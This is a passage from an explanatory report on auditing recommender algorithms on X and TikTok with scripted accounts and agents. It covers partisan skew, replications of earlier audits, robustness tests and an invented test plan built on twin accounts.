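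The labels account for some of this. Gauthier and colleagues counted nearly all political posts as either conservative or liberal, whereas Morosini and colleagues counted many as neutral. But the Following feeds also differed. Among real users, 32.0% of posts in the chronological feed were liberal and 14.6% were conservative. The agents saw more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones in that feed, even though most of the personas lean left. The agents had picked whom to follow from X's suggestions in one sitting, while most people have built their lists over years.

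Splitting users by politics shows a larger disagreement. For Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked one, an increase of 72%. For Republicans and independents it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, or 3%. The corresponding figures for the agents follow roughly from dividing the amplification of right-leaning posts by that of political posts:

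left-leaning personas: 1.223 / 1.181 ≈ 1.04, an increase of 4%

right-leaning personas: 1.245 / 1.087 ≈ 1.15, an increase of 15%

Ranking therefore moved the mix of political posts to the right for both political groups, among agents as well as people, but the shift was larger for Democrats among people and for right-leaning personas among agents. X may have changed between the studies, and the groups and labels don't match exactly, but the agents' follow lists could also explain the difference. Duskin and colleagues scored authors from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and found that ranking moved the average score by 0.12, while accounts with left-leaning and right-leaning networks differed by 1.54. To test these explanations, researchers could copy volunteers' follow lists to agents, run the agents on the days when the volunteers' feeds are recorded, and label all the posts by one method.

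*Rabble-Rousers* suggests why the size of the tilt might change over time. In its sample, Elon Musk's posts reached 94 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. Accounts that he replied to or retweeted also gained visibility, as did accounts that posted more agitating content. After the researchers controlled for these factors and for verification, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. This is a correlation, but if it reflects how ranking worked, the tilt could grow or shrink with Musk's activity, without any change in how X treats an ordinary user.

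#### Anger, toxicity and news

Under ranking, the participants in Milli and colleagues' study saw more hostile content, as the agents did. In the posts the participants saw, expressions of anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations and hostility towards the other political side by 0.24. These units can't be converted into the agents' percentages, so only the direction can be compared. Hostility rose for both left-leaning and right-leaning participants, as polarising posts did for both groups of agents. The gap in toxic posts between left-leaning and right-leaning agents has no such support from real users.

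One experiment with real users suggests the opposite. Duskin and colleagues report that Bandy and Lazovich (2023) found lower rates of toxic content in Twitter's ranked feed, although people with that feed saw more toxic content in total. This can happen if ranking makes people read more. Someone who reads 100 tweets, 4% of them toxic, sees four toxic tweets, while someone who reads 200, 3% of them toxic, sees six. An agent's sessions have a fixed length, so an audit with agents can measure the rate but not how much more a person would read.

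Scripted accounts and real users agree better on news. Ranking reduced posts from news organisations by 58% in Gauthier and colleagues' data. In Duskin and colleagues' audit, links to outside websites fell with ranking from about 19% to 1% of tweets for left-leaning accounts. For these accounts, links to unreliable sites fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all tweets but rose from 3.8% to 9.0% of links, so the same feeds could be used to claim either that ranking reduced unreliable information or that it made links less reliable, depending on the measure.

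#### Following and changing one's mind

Gauthier and colleagues could also measure how ranking affected people's political views. Among participants who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect. The researchers attribute this asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed. Of the participants who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The chronological feeds of those who switched then contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts, so the effect of ranking would have continued even if they had turned it off.

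The agents' political views were fixed in the prompt, and on average each followed 0.016 new accounts during the experiment. Their feeds could adapt to likes and opened threads but hardly at all to new follows. If following matters as much for people as Gauthier and colleagues suggest, running these agents for longer would not make their histories more like those of real users, whose follow lists would keep changing.

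## Repeated audits of TikTok and how long findings last

Agents and real users on X got somewhat different feeds, possibly because X had changed between the two studies. An auditor can check for such changes by rerunning the same script later. Researchers have tried this on TikTok, and some of the earlier results did not replicate. TikTok may have changed its recommender or how it responds to an account's actions, creators may have been posting different videos, or the second team may have measured something different.

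### The original audit

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran scripted accounts in pairs on TikTok's website between late June and mid-August 2021. Each pair had a control account and an active account, which scrolled through the same number of videos at the same time. Only the active account liked videos, followed creators or watched some videos for longer. Most pairs ran about 20 sessions, usually of around 90 videos each.

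In 11 sets of runs, both accounts only scrolled. About 70% of the videos in their feeds still differed, so the effect of any action had to be detected as a difference beyond that baseline.

Every factor Boeker and Urman tested changed the TikTok feed. Location mattered more than language, and follows had more influence than likes or watch time. It is unclear which of those two came second, because Boeker and Urman rank likes above watch time in their abstract but marginally below it in their results. They write that they can't confirm the Wall Street Journal's findings because follows had more influence than watch time, but the Journal never compared the two.

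Any such ranking depends on how often the accounts performed each action. The active accounts followed one creator every second session, and there is no common unit for comparing that with watching certain videos twice. The order might have been different if the accounts had followed fewer creators or watched more videos twice.

### Rebuilding the audit in 2025

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated this audit in January and February 2025. It also revisited findings from *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), which used data from real users as well as scripts. The work took about nine person-months over five months.

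Much of that time went into rebuilding the software. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, such as the database description, and the code for the other study was no longer available. TikTok had changed the structure of its web pages since 2021 and did so several more times during the replication. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, so the scripts needed rules for both. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up there.

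They also had to change the accounts' interests. One 2021 account had a list of 24 hashtags that included #euro2020, named after a football tournament that hardly anybody was posting about by 2025. The new list kept lasting tags such as #food and #cat, dropped #euro2020, and replaced #gta5, named after a video game, with #gta6.

| | Boeker and Urman | Mosnar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June to August 2021 | January and February 2025 |
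| Sessions per account | About 20, two a day | 4, about a day apart |
| Videos per session | About 90 or 150 | 250 |
| Creators followed | One every second session | 5 or 10 every session |
| Longest viewing | 400% of a video's length | 400% of a video's length |
| Action with the strongest effect | Following | Watching longer |

Location again had a strong effect, but user actions ranked differently. Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time had the strongest effect and following creators the second strongest, while likes mattered only when the account liked videos on particular topics or by particular creators. Less frequent following can't explain why follows no longer ranked first, because the 2025 accounts followed creators several times as often per video watched as the earlier accounts did.

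A simpler explanation is that the recommender may never have received many of the scripts' likes and follows. After the audit, the researchers requested the data that TikTok held on their accounts, as European law allows. The viewing histories matched the scripts' records almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, whereas likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. If many of the scripts' follows never reached the recommender, the audit shows that following a creator on the website did little in 2025, but not that TikTok now gives follows less weight than watch time.

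Data from real users give some support to the idea that watch time matters, but not to its rank among the factors that shape a feed. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds watched 93% of the average video, compared with 84% for the quarter with the least personalised feeds. Watching more may have made their feeds more personalised, or they may have watched more because the videos suited them.

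### When the measure changes the result

Mosnar and colleagues measured personalisation in several ways and got conflicting results. One measure was how much the average popularity of recommended videos fell from an account's first 125 videos to its last 125, on the assumption that a personalised feed contains more niche videos.

| What the active account did | Change in popularity, control accounts | Change in popularity, active accounts |
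|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −18.3% | −67.2% |
| Liked by topic or creator | −66.2% | −63.8% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −37.6% | −2.1% |
| Watched videos on chosen topics for longer | −64.4% | −69.7% |

By this measure, random likes and follows had a very large effect, and watching random videos for longer made the feed less personalised than doing nothing. But the control accounts in the first two rows behaved identically, and their results differ by 48 percentage points, about as much as those of the active and control accounts in the first row. Chance could therefore explain the whole effect.

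The conclusion that watch time matters most is based on a different measure, the share of video pairs with a hashtag in common. This similarity between active and control feeds fell by 2.1 percentage points when the active account watched random videos for longer, and by 1.4 points when it chose those videos by topic. It rose by 9.1 points when the account liked random videos. There is no obvious reason why random likes should make two feeds more alike, so this rise may also be due to chance, and it is several times larger than the falls used to rank watch time first. The researchers repeated some of the topic-based and creator-based runs and found no significant differences, but ran each random-choice test only once.

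The hashtag measure can also be made stricter or more lenient. With a strict version, feeds in different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. A lenient version counts a match if one hashtag contains another, so "cat" matches "cutecat" but would also match "education" and "vacation". With that version, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80 to 90% within the United States.

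The 2021 and 2025 audits of TikTok found that the feeds of identical accounts were 35% and 10% similar, but these figures aren't comparable because they measure similarity differently. Mosnar and colleagues suggest, based on these figures, that TikTok's recommendations became much more diverse between the audits. The 2021 figure is the share of videos that appeared in both feeds, while the 2025 figure is the average hashtag similarity over every possible pair of videos, one from each feed. If two accounts see the same ten videos, and no two of these videos share a hashtag, the feeds are 100% similar by the first measure but 10% similar by the second, because only ten of the 100 pairs match.

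Boeker and Urman's own results had a similar problem. Accounts that watched selected videos for 25% of their length diverged from their controls faster than accounts that watched for 75%. But the videos within a feed became more alike faster for the accounts that watched for 75%. They concluded that longer viewing has more influence, but only the second measure supports this.

### The Finnish replication

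*Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022) describes the Finnish test that found no rabbit hole. AlgorithmWatch dates the test to December 2021, but Aarne's table of runs covers 31 October to 27 November. He ran 14 experiments on TikTok's website, mostly from Finland, using accounts scripted to favour topics such as politics, school, cooking and frisbee golf. These accounts watched matching videos twice or liked them, and usually skipped the rest. None clearly received more content on its topic than accounts scripted without a preferred topic.

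For his closest copy of the Journal's depression test, Aarne connected through Atlanta. TikTok required a US phone number, which he didn't have, so the script ran without logging in, in one session of almost six hours. It was shown only two videos about depression, the first after about 700 others. The first sad video shown to the Journal's account was the 15th.

Aarne thinks TikTok most likely weakened personalisation in response to the Journal's reporting. In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos, giving sadness as an example. The announcement came after his runs had finished, though TikTok could have started the tests earlier. His explanation is plausible but conjectural, because he had no results from the same script before the supposed change.

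The scripts may also have differed. Aarne's copy watched every video once and the matching ones twice, whereas the Journal's account swiped past off-topic videos, which gives the recommender evidence of what to avoid. Because only two of roughly 1,100 videos matched, the copy also gave TikTok almost no evidence of interest in the topic. Its result shows that TikTok offered a new visitor few videos about depression, but hardly tests whether it would have offered more to someone who kept watching videos about depression.

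The school account is better evidence of weak personalisation. Over 27 hours, it watched about 3.5% of its videos twice and skipped the rest, yet its feed didn't become noticeably more about school. But Aarne mentions other possible reasons, including the small supply of Finnish videos, the use of the website instead of the app, and sessions that lasted for hours. For example, TikTok might limit how many videos on one topic it shows per session, which would affect an hours-long scripted session more than a real user's ten-minute visit.

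If Aarne is right about the cause, the Journal's finding stopped being true because the Journal published it. Auditors who hope to change a platform should expect this and plan to repeat their tests after publication.

### Partisan skew in the 2024 election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the election audit described at the start. Each week for 27 weeks, the researchers created 21 accounts with stated ages of 22 to 24, each on its own phone, and made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, for a minute each. After a day's break, it spent the rest of the week on the For You feed, watching each video for up to ten seconds. A few accounts in Georgia skipped the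 first day's political training.

Of 567 runs, 323 met the researchers' criteria. In some of the others, TikTok suspended the account or the phone lost its connection. The accounts in the 323 runs received 284,093 recommendations. About a quarter of these had English transcripts, which three language models classified by political stance.

In the published figures, Republican accounts saw about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts saw favouring theirs, and Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content favouring the other side than Republican accounts did. Both differences are apparently in percentage points. Most of the extra opposing content that Democratic accounts saw attacked the Democrats. In the researchers' comparison, anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican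 accounts saw.

A recommender that ignores politics could produce such a gap if one side's videos were more popular. Suppose partisan videos are split evenly between the parties, but the Republican ones get 20% more likes, and the recommender picks videos in proportion to likes. Every account, whatever its politics, then gets 1.2 / 2.2 ≈ 54.5% Republican videos and 45.5% Democratic ones. Republican accounts therefore see nine percentage points more videos from their own side than Democratic accounts do.

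Ibrahim and colleagues tested explanations of this kind with 48 models in which recommendations depended only on public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and followers. The observed skew was much larger than the models predicted. The researchers also calculated that the Republican lead in a combined engagement measure would have to be 9.4 times as large to explain the skew.

These tests make ordinary popularity an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out watch time, which TikTok doesn't publish. If people watch attacks on Democrats for longer than other political videos, a recommender that maximises watch time would favour those attacks without any rule about parties. The 9.4 figure covers only publicly visible engagement, so it doesn't limit how large this effect could be. The training could also have contributed, because eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders,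 while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators, whose audiences may watch different things.

According to Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests*, TikTok called the study an "artificial experiment with fake accounts" that doesn't reflect how people use the app. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, replied that the recommender wasn't just giving people what they want, since Democratic accounts saw so many attacks on their own side. His reply answers the suggestion that the feeds only reinforced each account's preferences, but it doesn't address TikTok's objection that the accounts were unrealistic.

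TikTok's objection does little to weaken the claim that its recommender responded unequally to the two kinds of training, since both groups of accounts followed the same rule. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* notes that the same team had earlier found a left-leaning skew on YouTube, so the team's general approach doesn't always produce a Republican skew.

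The objection is much stronger if someone applies the figures to voters. After the first day, the accounts gave every video about the same attention, so the audit measured how long one day of viewing affected the feed. A real Democrat might skip the attacks or watch them angrily to the end, and the feed would adapt to either. The study supports the claim that young adults who joined TikTok in these three states and began with a day of partisan videos could have seen this imbalance in their first week. It doesn't estimate the imbalance for older or long-standing users, and the researchers did not measure whether the videos changed anyone's opinions or vote.

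The auditors also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had shifted towards their own side. This is consistent with the audit but only weakly supports it. The sample wasn't representative, and the questions covered the 12 months from March 2024. Donald Trump won the election during that time, which could have led to more pro-Trump videos in feeds even if the recommender was unbiased.

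### Separating a changed algorithm from changed content

The election researchers trained new accounts in the same way every week, so their audit is also a test repeated over time. Recommendations became more partisan for both groups as the election approached. The researchers don't know whether the recommender, the videos or other users' behaviour caused this. The training channels stayed almost the same, but the accounts watched each channel's latest videos, so the training may also have become more partisan.

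An auditor can remove some changes in content by running active and control accounts simultaneously on each date, as Boeker and Urman did, and comparing the gaps:

change in response = (active₂ − control₂) − (active₁ − control₁)

Suppose an account scripted to show interest in forestry gets 30% forestry videos in March, while its control gets 5%. In September they get 45% and 20%. The gap is 25 percentage points both times, which suggests that forestry has become more popular in general and that the response to the account's interest is unchanged. But the forestry account saw six times as much forestry as its control in March and only 2.25 times as much in September, so an auditor who compared ratios would report that personalisation had weakened. Auditors should therefore choose their measures before the first run and report all of them, even if the results conflict.

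The subtraction works only if new content affects both accounts equally. If creators post many new forestry videos and TikTok shows them only to forestry fans, the gap between the accounts grows even though the recommender hasn't changed. Counting the recent videos on the topic that a search returns on each date would help reveal this.

Running a fixed reference script every week helps to show when a change happened, whereas two audits three and a half years apart can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. A jump in many topics within a day or two would suggest a new version of the recommender, and a slow drift in one topic would suggest a change in content, though neither pattern would prove the cause. Boeker and Urman saw the differences between paired feeds drop regularly around weekends and presumed that TikTok was releasing new software, but the drops may also have occurred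 because people post and watch different things at weekends.

The reference script should avoid topics that go out of date. It could watch every tenth video twice, whatever the subject, while other scripts follow lasting interests such as cooking. The auditor should run several identical pairs each time, because a change between dates means little unless it is larger than the differences between pairs on the same date. The auditor could also check the account's data file to see whether TikTok still records the script's actions. A company can test its recommender more directly by giving the old and new models the same histories and candidate videos. It can also check whether retraining on slightly different data is enough to change the results.

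### TikTok's American recommender after January 2026

In January 2026, a new joint venture took over TikTok's US operations. *TikTok inks joint venture deal for US operations* (Li, 2026) reports that investors including Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX hold 80.1% of the venture, while TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, keeps 19.9%. According to the announcement on Silver Lake's website, the venture "will retrain, test, and update" the recommender on US user data. It will also set content moderation policies for American users, according to Fortune (2026).

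It is not clear how far the venture has carried out these plans. Experts told Good Morning America that the details of its control over the algorithm remained unclear. A change of owner doesn't by itself alter a feed, but retraining could, because the model would learn from a different mix of histories. New moderation rules could change which videos are available even if the model stayed the same.

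All the American results in this section, and the Journal's, predate the handover. They are still evidence of what TikTok did during the 2024 campaign, but they can't establish what the app is showing Americans before the midterm elections of November 2026. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 scripted accounts around the 2024 election, so a new audit could now be compared with two sets of records from that period.

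To find out what the retraining did, an auditor would ideally compare results from before and after it in both the United States and a country outside the deal, such as Canada. If the response to a reference script changed only in the United States, a worldwide update or trend would be an unlikely cause. Mosnar and colleagues published their code and data from early 2025, but they tested likes, follows and watch time only with accounts that appeared to be in the United States.

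## Robustness tests and what they add to an audit

Repeating an audit shows whether its finding lasts. In a robustness test, researchers deliberately change the inputs, data or settings behind a result to see whether it holds. The term covers three procedures that support different claims.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester compares | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
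| Stability of the model | Training data or random seed | Recommendations from the retrained copies | That an output is not an accident of one training run |
| Stability of the finding | Script settings that seem equally reasonable | The audit's outcome under each setting | A response claim, for the range of scripts tested |
| Search for the worst input | Whatever makes the outcome more extreme | The most extreme output so far | An existence claim |

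None of these tests supports a prevalence claim by itself, because none of them measures how common each kind of history is among users.

### One deleted record and many changed lists

*Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a single log entry can affect a retrained model. The researchers trained each recommender twice, once on all the records and once on the same records with one user's interaction deleted, added or replaced. Both runs used the same random seed, so the two models would otherwise have been identical. The researchers then had both models rank every item for each test case and compared the two lists.

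One of the two measures of overlap used is top-10 Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that appear in both top tens divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the lists share five items, the similarity is 5 / 15, or about 0.33. This measure ignores the order of the items.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account. Let o₁ be the share of items that the lists have in common at the top position, o₂ the share among the top two, and so on. Then

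RBO = (1 − p) × (o₁ + p × o₂ + p² × o₃ + …)

The constant p, for which the paper recommends 0.9, determines how quickly lower positions lose weight. If one list begins A, B, C and the other begins B, A, D, the shares of items in common in the top one, two and three positions are 0, 1 and 2/3. These positions contribute 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 + 0.54) = 0.144 to the score, compared with 0.271 if the lists agreed.

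The table shows the RBO on Foursquare, a dataset of visits to places, after deleting one random interaction. It also shows two accuracy measures, recall at 10 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the item the user chose.

| Model | RBO | MRR before and after | Recall at 10 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 89.8% / 89.7% |
| TiSASRec | 0.91 | 0.821 / 0.821 | 89.6% / 89.7% |
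| JODIE | 0.83 | 0.826 / 0.826 | 88.6% / 88.3% |
| LatentCross | 0.93 | 0.806 / 0.806 | 87.1% / 87.1% |

The paper doesn't name the dataset for the accuracy figures. It is probably not Foursquare, which the researchers describe as the hardest to predict. But they report the same pattern in general, in which the lists change and accuracy stays almost the same.

Researchers give two reasons why changing one training record can reorder a model's recommendations. The change alters one update of the model during training, which alters every later update. Training also rewards the model only for ranking the user's next item highly, so it puts little constraint on the order of the other items.

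According to Oh and colleagues, two randomly shuffled lists have an RBO of about 0.5, which would put the LSTM's 0.78 roughly halfway between shuffled and identical lists. This benchmark doesn't fit the formula with p = 0.9. Two shuffled lists of N items share, on average, a fraction d/N of their top d items, so the formula gives about 10/N, or 0.002 for Foursquare's 5,597 places. Weighting all depths equally would give 0.5. The published scores may therefore mostly describe the lower part of the ranking, which no user sees.

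Top-10 Jaccard similarity is a better guide to what users see. In *FINEST*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024) deleted 0.1% of interactions at random and retrained three sequential models on Foursquare and a music-listening dataset. The top-10 lists before and after the deletion had a Jaccard similarity between 0.17 and 0.35, meaning they shared about three to five items.

The paper also presents a way to make recommenders more stable. It takes the original model's lists as a reference, then continues training on slightly altered data while penalising changes to the top of each list. For one model on the music data, Jaccard similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and recall at 10 rose from 27.7% to 29.9%. But this method also preserves quirks that the reference model acquired by accident in training. If that model responded oddly to scripted histories, the retrained copies might do so too, and an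 auditor would then see the same result persist through every update.

Changing only the random seed can have an even larger effect. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) describes a model that ranks molecules and proteins for drug research. Copies trained with different seeds had similar test performance but shared only about two items per top-ten list. Accuracy can also vary with the seed. In *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023), one model's MRR ranged from 0.159 to 0.250 across many seeds on a small extract of one dataset.

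Real retraining usually adds months of new data instead of changing one record. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose a test for this. They train an old model on a first period and a new model on both periods, after relabelling half of the items in the second period so that they look new. Then

stability = 1 − (old model's accuracy on the first period − new model's accuracy on the first period)

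plasticity = new model's accuracy on the second period − old model's accuracy on the second period

In a preliminary test on book reviews, a neural recommender had a stability of 1.008 and a plasticity of 0.276. It adapted to the new period without getting worse at predicting the old one. Both measures are based on accuracy, so a stability close to 1 doesn't show that users would keep getting the same recommendations.

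### Different videos, same finding

A recommendation list can change without changing an audit's finding. Suppose a scripted account gets ten videos before an update and ten completely different ones after it, and three videos in each feed are political. The Jaccard similarity is 0, but the political share is 30% both times. Now suppose the update replaces only the three political videos, with cooking videos. The two feeds share seven of 13 distinct videos, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.54, but the political share falls from 30% to zero. An auditor should therefore measure the stability of the outcome itself.

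Lists can change while their composition stays similar. *Sequential Recommendation with Diffusion Models* (2023) shows the top five films for one user under three random seeds. The films differ, but all are action, adventure or science fiction. In the drug study, the researchers also counted how many of the top five candidates were real hits in a smaller set with known measurements. For each query, two copies differed on average by 0.32 hits when ranking molecules and 0.55 when ranking proteins. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because almost half of the measured pairs had already been used to train or select the models.

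In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) measured separately how much a recommendation list changes and in which direction. They tested language models that recommend items from a text version of the user's history. They added a sentence stating the user's gender, age or both, and left the history unchanged. Since rewording a prompt can also change the output, they ran three paraphrases without the extra sentence for comparison. The paraphrases did change the lists, but the extra sentence changed them more on average. In all six combinations of dataset and model, it also moved the lists towards items that were especially popular in the user's demographic group.

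Whether instability matters for an audit depends on whether it affects accounts separately or together. In an invented example, each scripted account sees ten videos, and 30% of videos are political on average. The political share of a single feed varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or 14.5 percentage points. If the accounts vary separately, the average share over 100 of them has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

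Now suppose that retrained copies of the model also differ in how much politics they show to this kind of account, with a standard deviation of 5 points. All 100 accounts use the same copy, so this error doesn't average out:

100 accounts, one copy: √(1.45² + 5²) ≈ 5.2 points

10,000 accounts, one copy: √(0.145² + 5²) ≈ 5.0 points

100 accounts spread over ten copies: √(1.45² + 5²/10) ≈ 2.1 points

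An auditor who wants to describe the platform's usual behaviour should therefore run a few accounts after each of several updates instead of thousands in one week. A claim about what the platform recommended that week doesn't require this, because only the copy of the model in use at the time matters.

The instability may also be greater for scripted accounts than for most people. Oh and colleagues found that lists changed more for users whose choices the model predicted poorly. A model might predict a script's unusual choices poorly, but the researchers did not test scripted accounts.

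### Five kinds of robustness

Engineers also test changes other than deleting a record. *RGRecSys* (Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which presents software for testing recommenders, divides robustness into five categories and demonstrates each on 100,000 film ratings from 943 users. For each category, the table adds the closest equivalent in an audit.

| Category | Demonstration | Equivalent in an audit |
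|---|---|---|
| Sub-population | Separate results for women and men | Separate results for each type of account |
| Distributional shift | 26% women in the training data, 50% in the test data | A different mix of account types |
| Transformation | Users' ages changed by up to 10% at test time | A different stated age with the same history |
| Attack | 10% of the training ratings replaced with random ones | None that an outsider could run responsibly |
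| Sparsity | 25% of each user's ratings removed | A shorter history |

The models performed much worse for women, and all of them performed worse when the researchers raised the proportion of women in the test data. The second result may follow from the first. If accuracy is 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women (invented figures), the average is 0.774 with 26% women and 0.75 with 50%, although accuracy for each group is unchanged. Auditors can avoid this ambiguity by reporting results for each type of account separately. Ovaisi and colleagues caution that they used too few trials and too little data for strong conclusions about the models.

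An auditor would have to measure the audit's own outcome instead of accuracy. The categories also mix accidental and deliberate changes. The survey *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from robustness to problems such as noise and sparse data. By this distinction, the random ratings in the *RGRecSys* demonstration resemble noise more than an attack, because an attacker would choose the ratings that do the most damage.

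### Searching for the worst case

Oh and colleagues show how much worse a chosen change can be than a random one. They linked each interaction to the same user's next interaction and to the next interaction with the same item. They then altered the interaction that led to the most later ones through these links, assuming its effects would spread furthest during training. On Foursquare, LatentCross was the most stable of the four models after a random deletion, with an RBO of 0.93. Deleting the chosen interaction reduced this to 0.67, and replacing its item with the least popular one reduced it to 0.52. The random deletion is a better guide to ordinary data errors, while the targeted changes show what an attacker could achieve.

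An auditor can't edit the platform's training data but can search for account behaviour that produces an extreme feed. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) designed *AutoLike* to do this on TikTok using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. An examiner chooses a target, such as sad videos about mental health. Software gives each recommended video a score from 0 to 1 for the topic and another for sadness, and calculates

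reward = 1 − (distance between the video's scores and the target) / √2

If the target is (1, 1) and a video scores 0.9 for topic and 0.8 for sadness, the distance is about 0.22 and the reward 0.84. Over thousands of videos, the program would learn when to like, watch, bookmark, repost or skip to get more videos like this.

The published experiments did not include this learning, because it would have taken too long and TikTok's bot detection interfered. Instead, each account followed a fixed rule of liking every video that the software classified as on target and skipping the rest. It did this for at least 100 videos and until it had liked four of the last ten, then scrolled through 50 more without liking any. A control account only scrolled.

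The account that liked pet videos got about three times as many of them as the control, and the one that liked sports videos got about twice as many. An account that liked sad videos on any topic got no more of them than the control. The account that liked sad mental health videos had got twice as many of them as the control when it reached its target, after 125 videos, and three times as many by the end. These mental health videos included some about depression and self-harm.

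This supports the existence claim that TikTok could recommend such videos to an account that had expressed an interest only through its actions in the feed. It doesn't show how reliably the rule works. Le and colleagues ran one account per experiment, so they can't tell how much of each difference was drift between otherwise identical accounts. An account could also reach the target without steering the feed. If the share of on-target videos stays at 15%, any given set of ten has a 5% chance of containing at least four, so an account that scrolls long enough will eventually meet the condition.

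The multiples also depend on the software's labels. The researchers checked its topic labels on 126 videos, half of them about mental health. It correctly labelled 87% of the mental health videos but wrongly gave 26% of the others the same label. At these error rates, if one video in ten in a feed were about mental health, only 27% of the videos labelled as mental health would actually be about it. The mental health experiment probably had fewer errors, because it used a stricter threshold and also required sadness. A claim that a feed contained at least some of these videos avoids the problem, because someone can watch them to check.

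We also can't tell from the search how many people get such feeds. The rule's actions are meant to steer the feed, whereas people usually watch for other reasons. A program that really learned from its rewards might find a more effective rule that resembled human behaviour even less.

A successful search can still be the starting point for a response claim. The most extreme of many feeds is probably extreme partly by chance, so the auditor should rerun the successful rule on new accounts and compare them with accounts that like random videos at the same rate.

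### A test plan with twin accounts

Testing whether a finding is stable begins with measuring noise. Twin accounts are two accounts with identical settings that follow the same script at the same time, so any difference between their feeds is noise. Mosnar and colleagues included such pairs in their TikTok audit. Larger groups of identical accounts serve the same purpose. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used ten accounts trained on left-leaning videos, ten trained on right-leaning ones, and five left untrained.

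Recording the feed can change an account's history, because videos play automatically. The researchers in the comments audit avoided this by requesting recommendations from TikTok's servers, saving the first ten and ending the session before any video played. The platform may also choose some videos before the account acts. Boeker and Urman found that TikTok's website loaded about 30 posts whenever they opened it, so an auditor shouldn't expect a like to affect them.

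*Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes this kind of randomness from uncertainty about whether the researchers' choices were appropriate, and recommends testing several settings to address that uncertainty. Chandio and colleagues did this by varying the settings of their YouTube scripts. The following plan combines both kinds of test and moves gradually from scripted to human behaviour. All its numbers are invented.

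An auditor studies a short-video platform with pairs of accounts that differ only in stated age, 20 or 40. Each account watches the same 200 fitness videos to the end, follows nobody and never searches. The auditor then counts dieting videos and stock-trading tips among the next 100 recommendations. The younger accounts get 8 percentage points more dieting videos and 9 points more trading tips.

The auditor first runs 50 pairs of twins, all with a stated age of 20. The average difference is close to zero for both topics, but the differences between individual pairs have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The margin of error for an average over 50 pairs is then

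1.96 × 5.7 / √50 ≈ 1.6 points

Both gaps are well outside this margin. With a single pair, the margin would have been about 11 points, too wide for either gap to be meaningful.

Next, the auditor changes one feature of the script at a time, making the same change for both ages. In one version the accounts stop some videos early, as people do. In another they make ten searches, and in a third they follow 150 accounts.

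The auditor then replaces part of the script with recorded human behaviour. Fifty people have donated their data, and each pair of accounts copies one donor. At the 25% stage, 50 of the 200 videos come from the donor's record, with the donor's watch times and a quarter of the donor's likes, follows and searches. At 100%, the accounts replay 200 videos from the donor's record with all these actions, and only the stated age differs within the pair.

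| Setting, 50 pairs each | Gap in dieting videos (points) | Gap in trading tips (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Twins with the same age | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Original script | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Irregular watch times | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Ten searches | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| 150 accounts followed | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 25% recorded behaviour | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| 50% recorded behaviour | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 75% recorded behaviour | 6.3 | 0.9 |
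| 100% recorded behaviour | 5.9 | 0.2 |

The finding about dieting videos still holds with fully recorded histories, where the gap is 5.9 ± 1.6 points. The gap seems to shrink as behaviour becomes more human, but the 2.1-point drop from the original script is within the margin of about 2.3 points for a difference between two rows.

The finding about trading tips disappears at 100%, where the range is −1.4 to 1.8 points, so the auditor can rule out a gap near 9 points for histories like these. The row for followed accounts suggests that the platform relies on stated age mainly until it has data on whom a user follows. The original result still holds for scripts that follow nobody, and perhaps for new users who do the same, but the auditor shouldn't apply it to people with established accounts.

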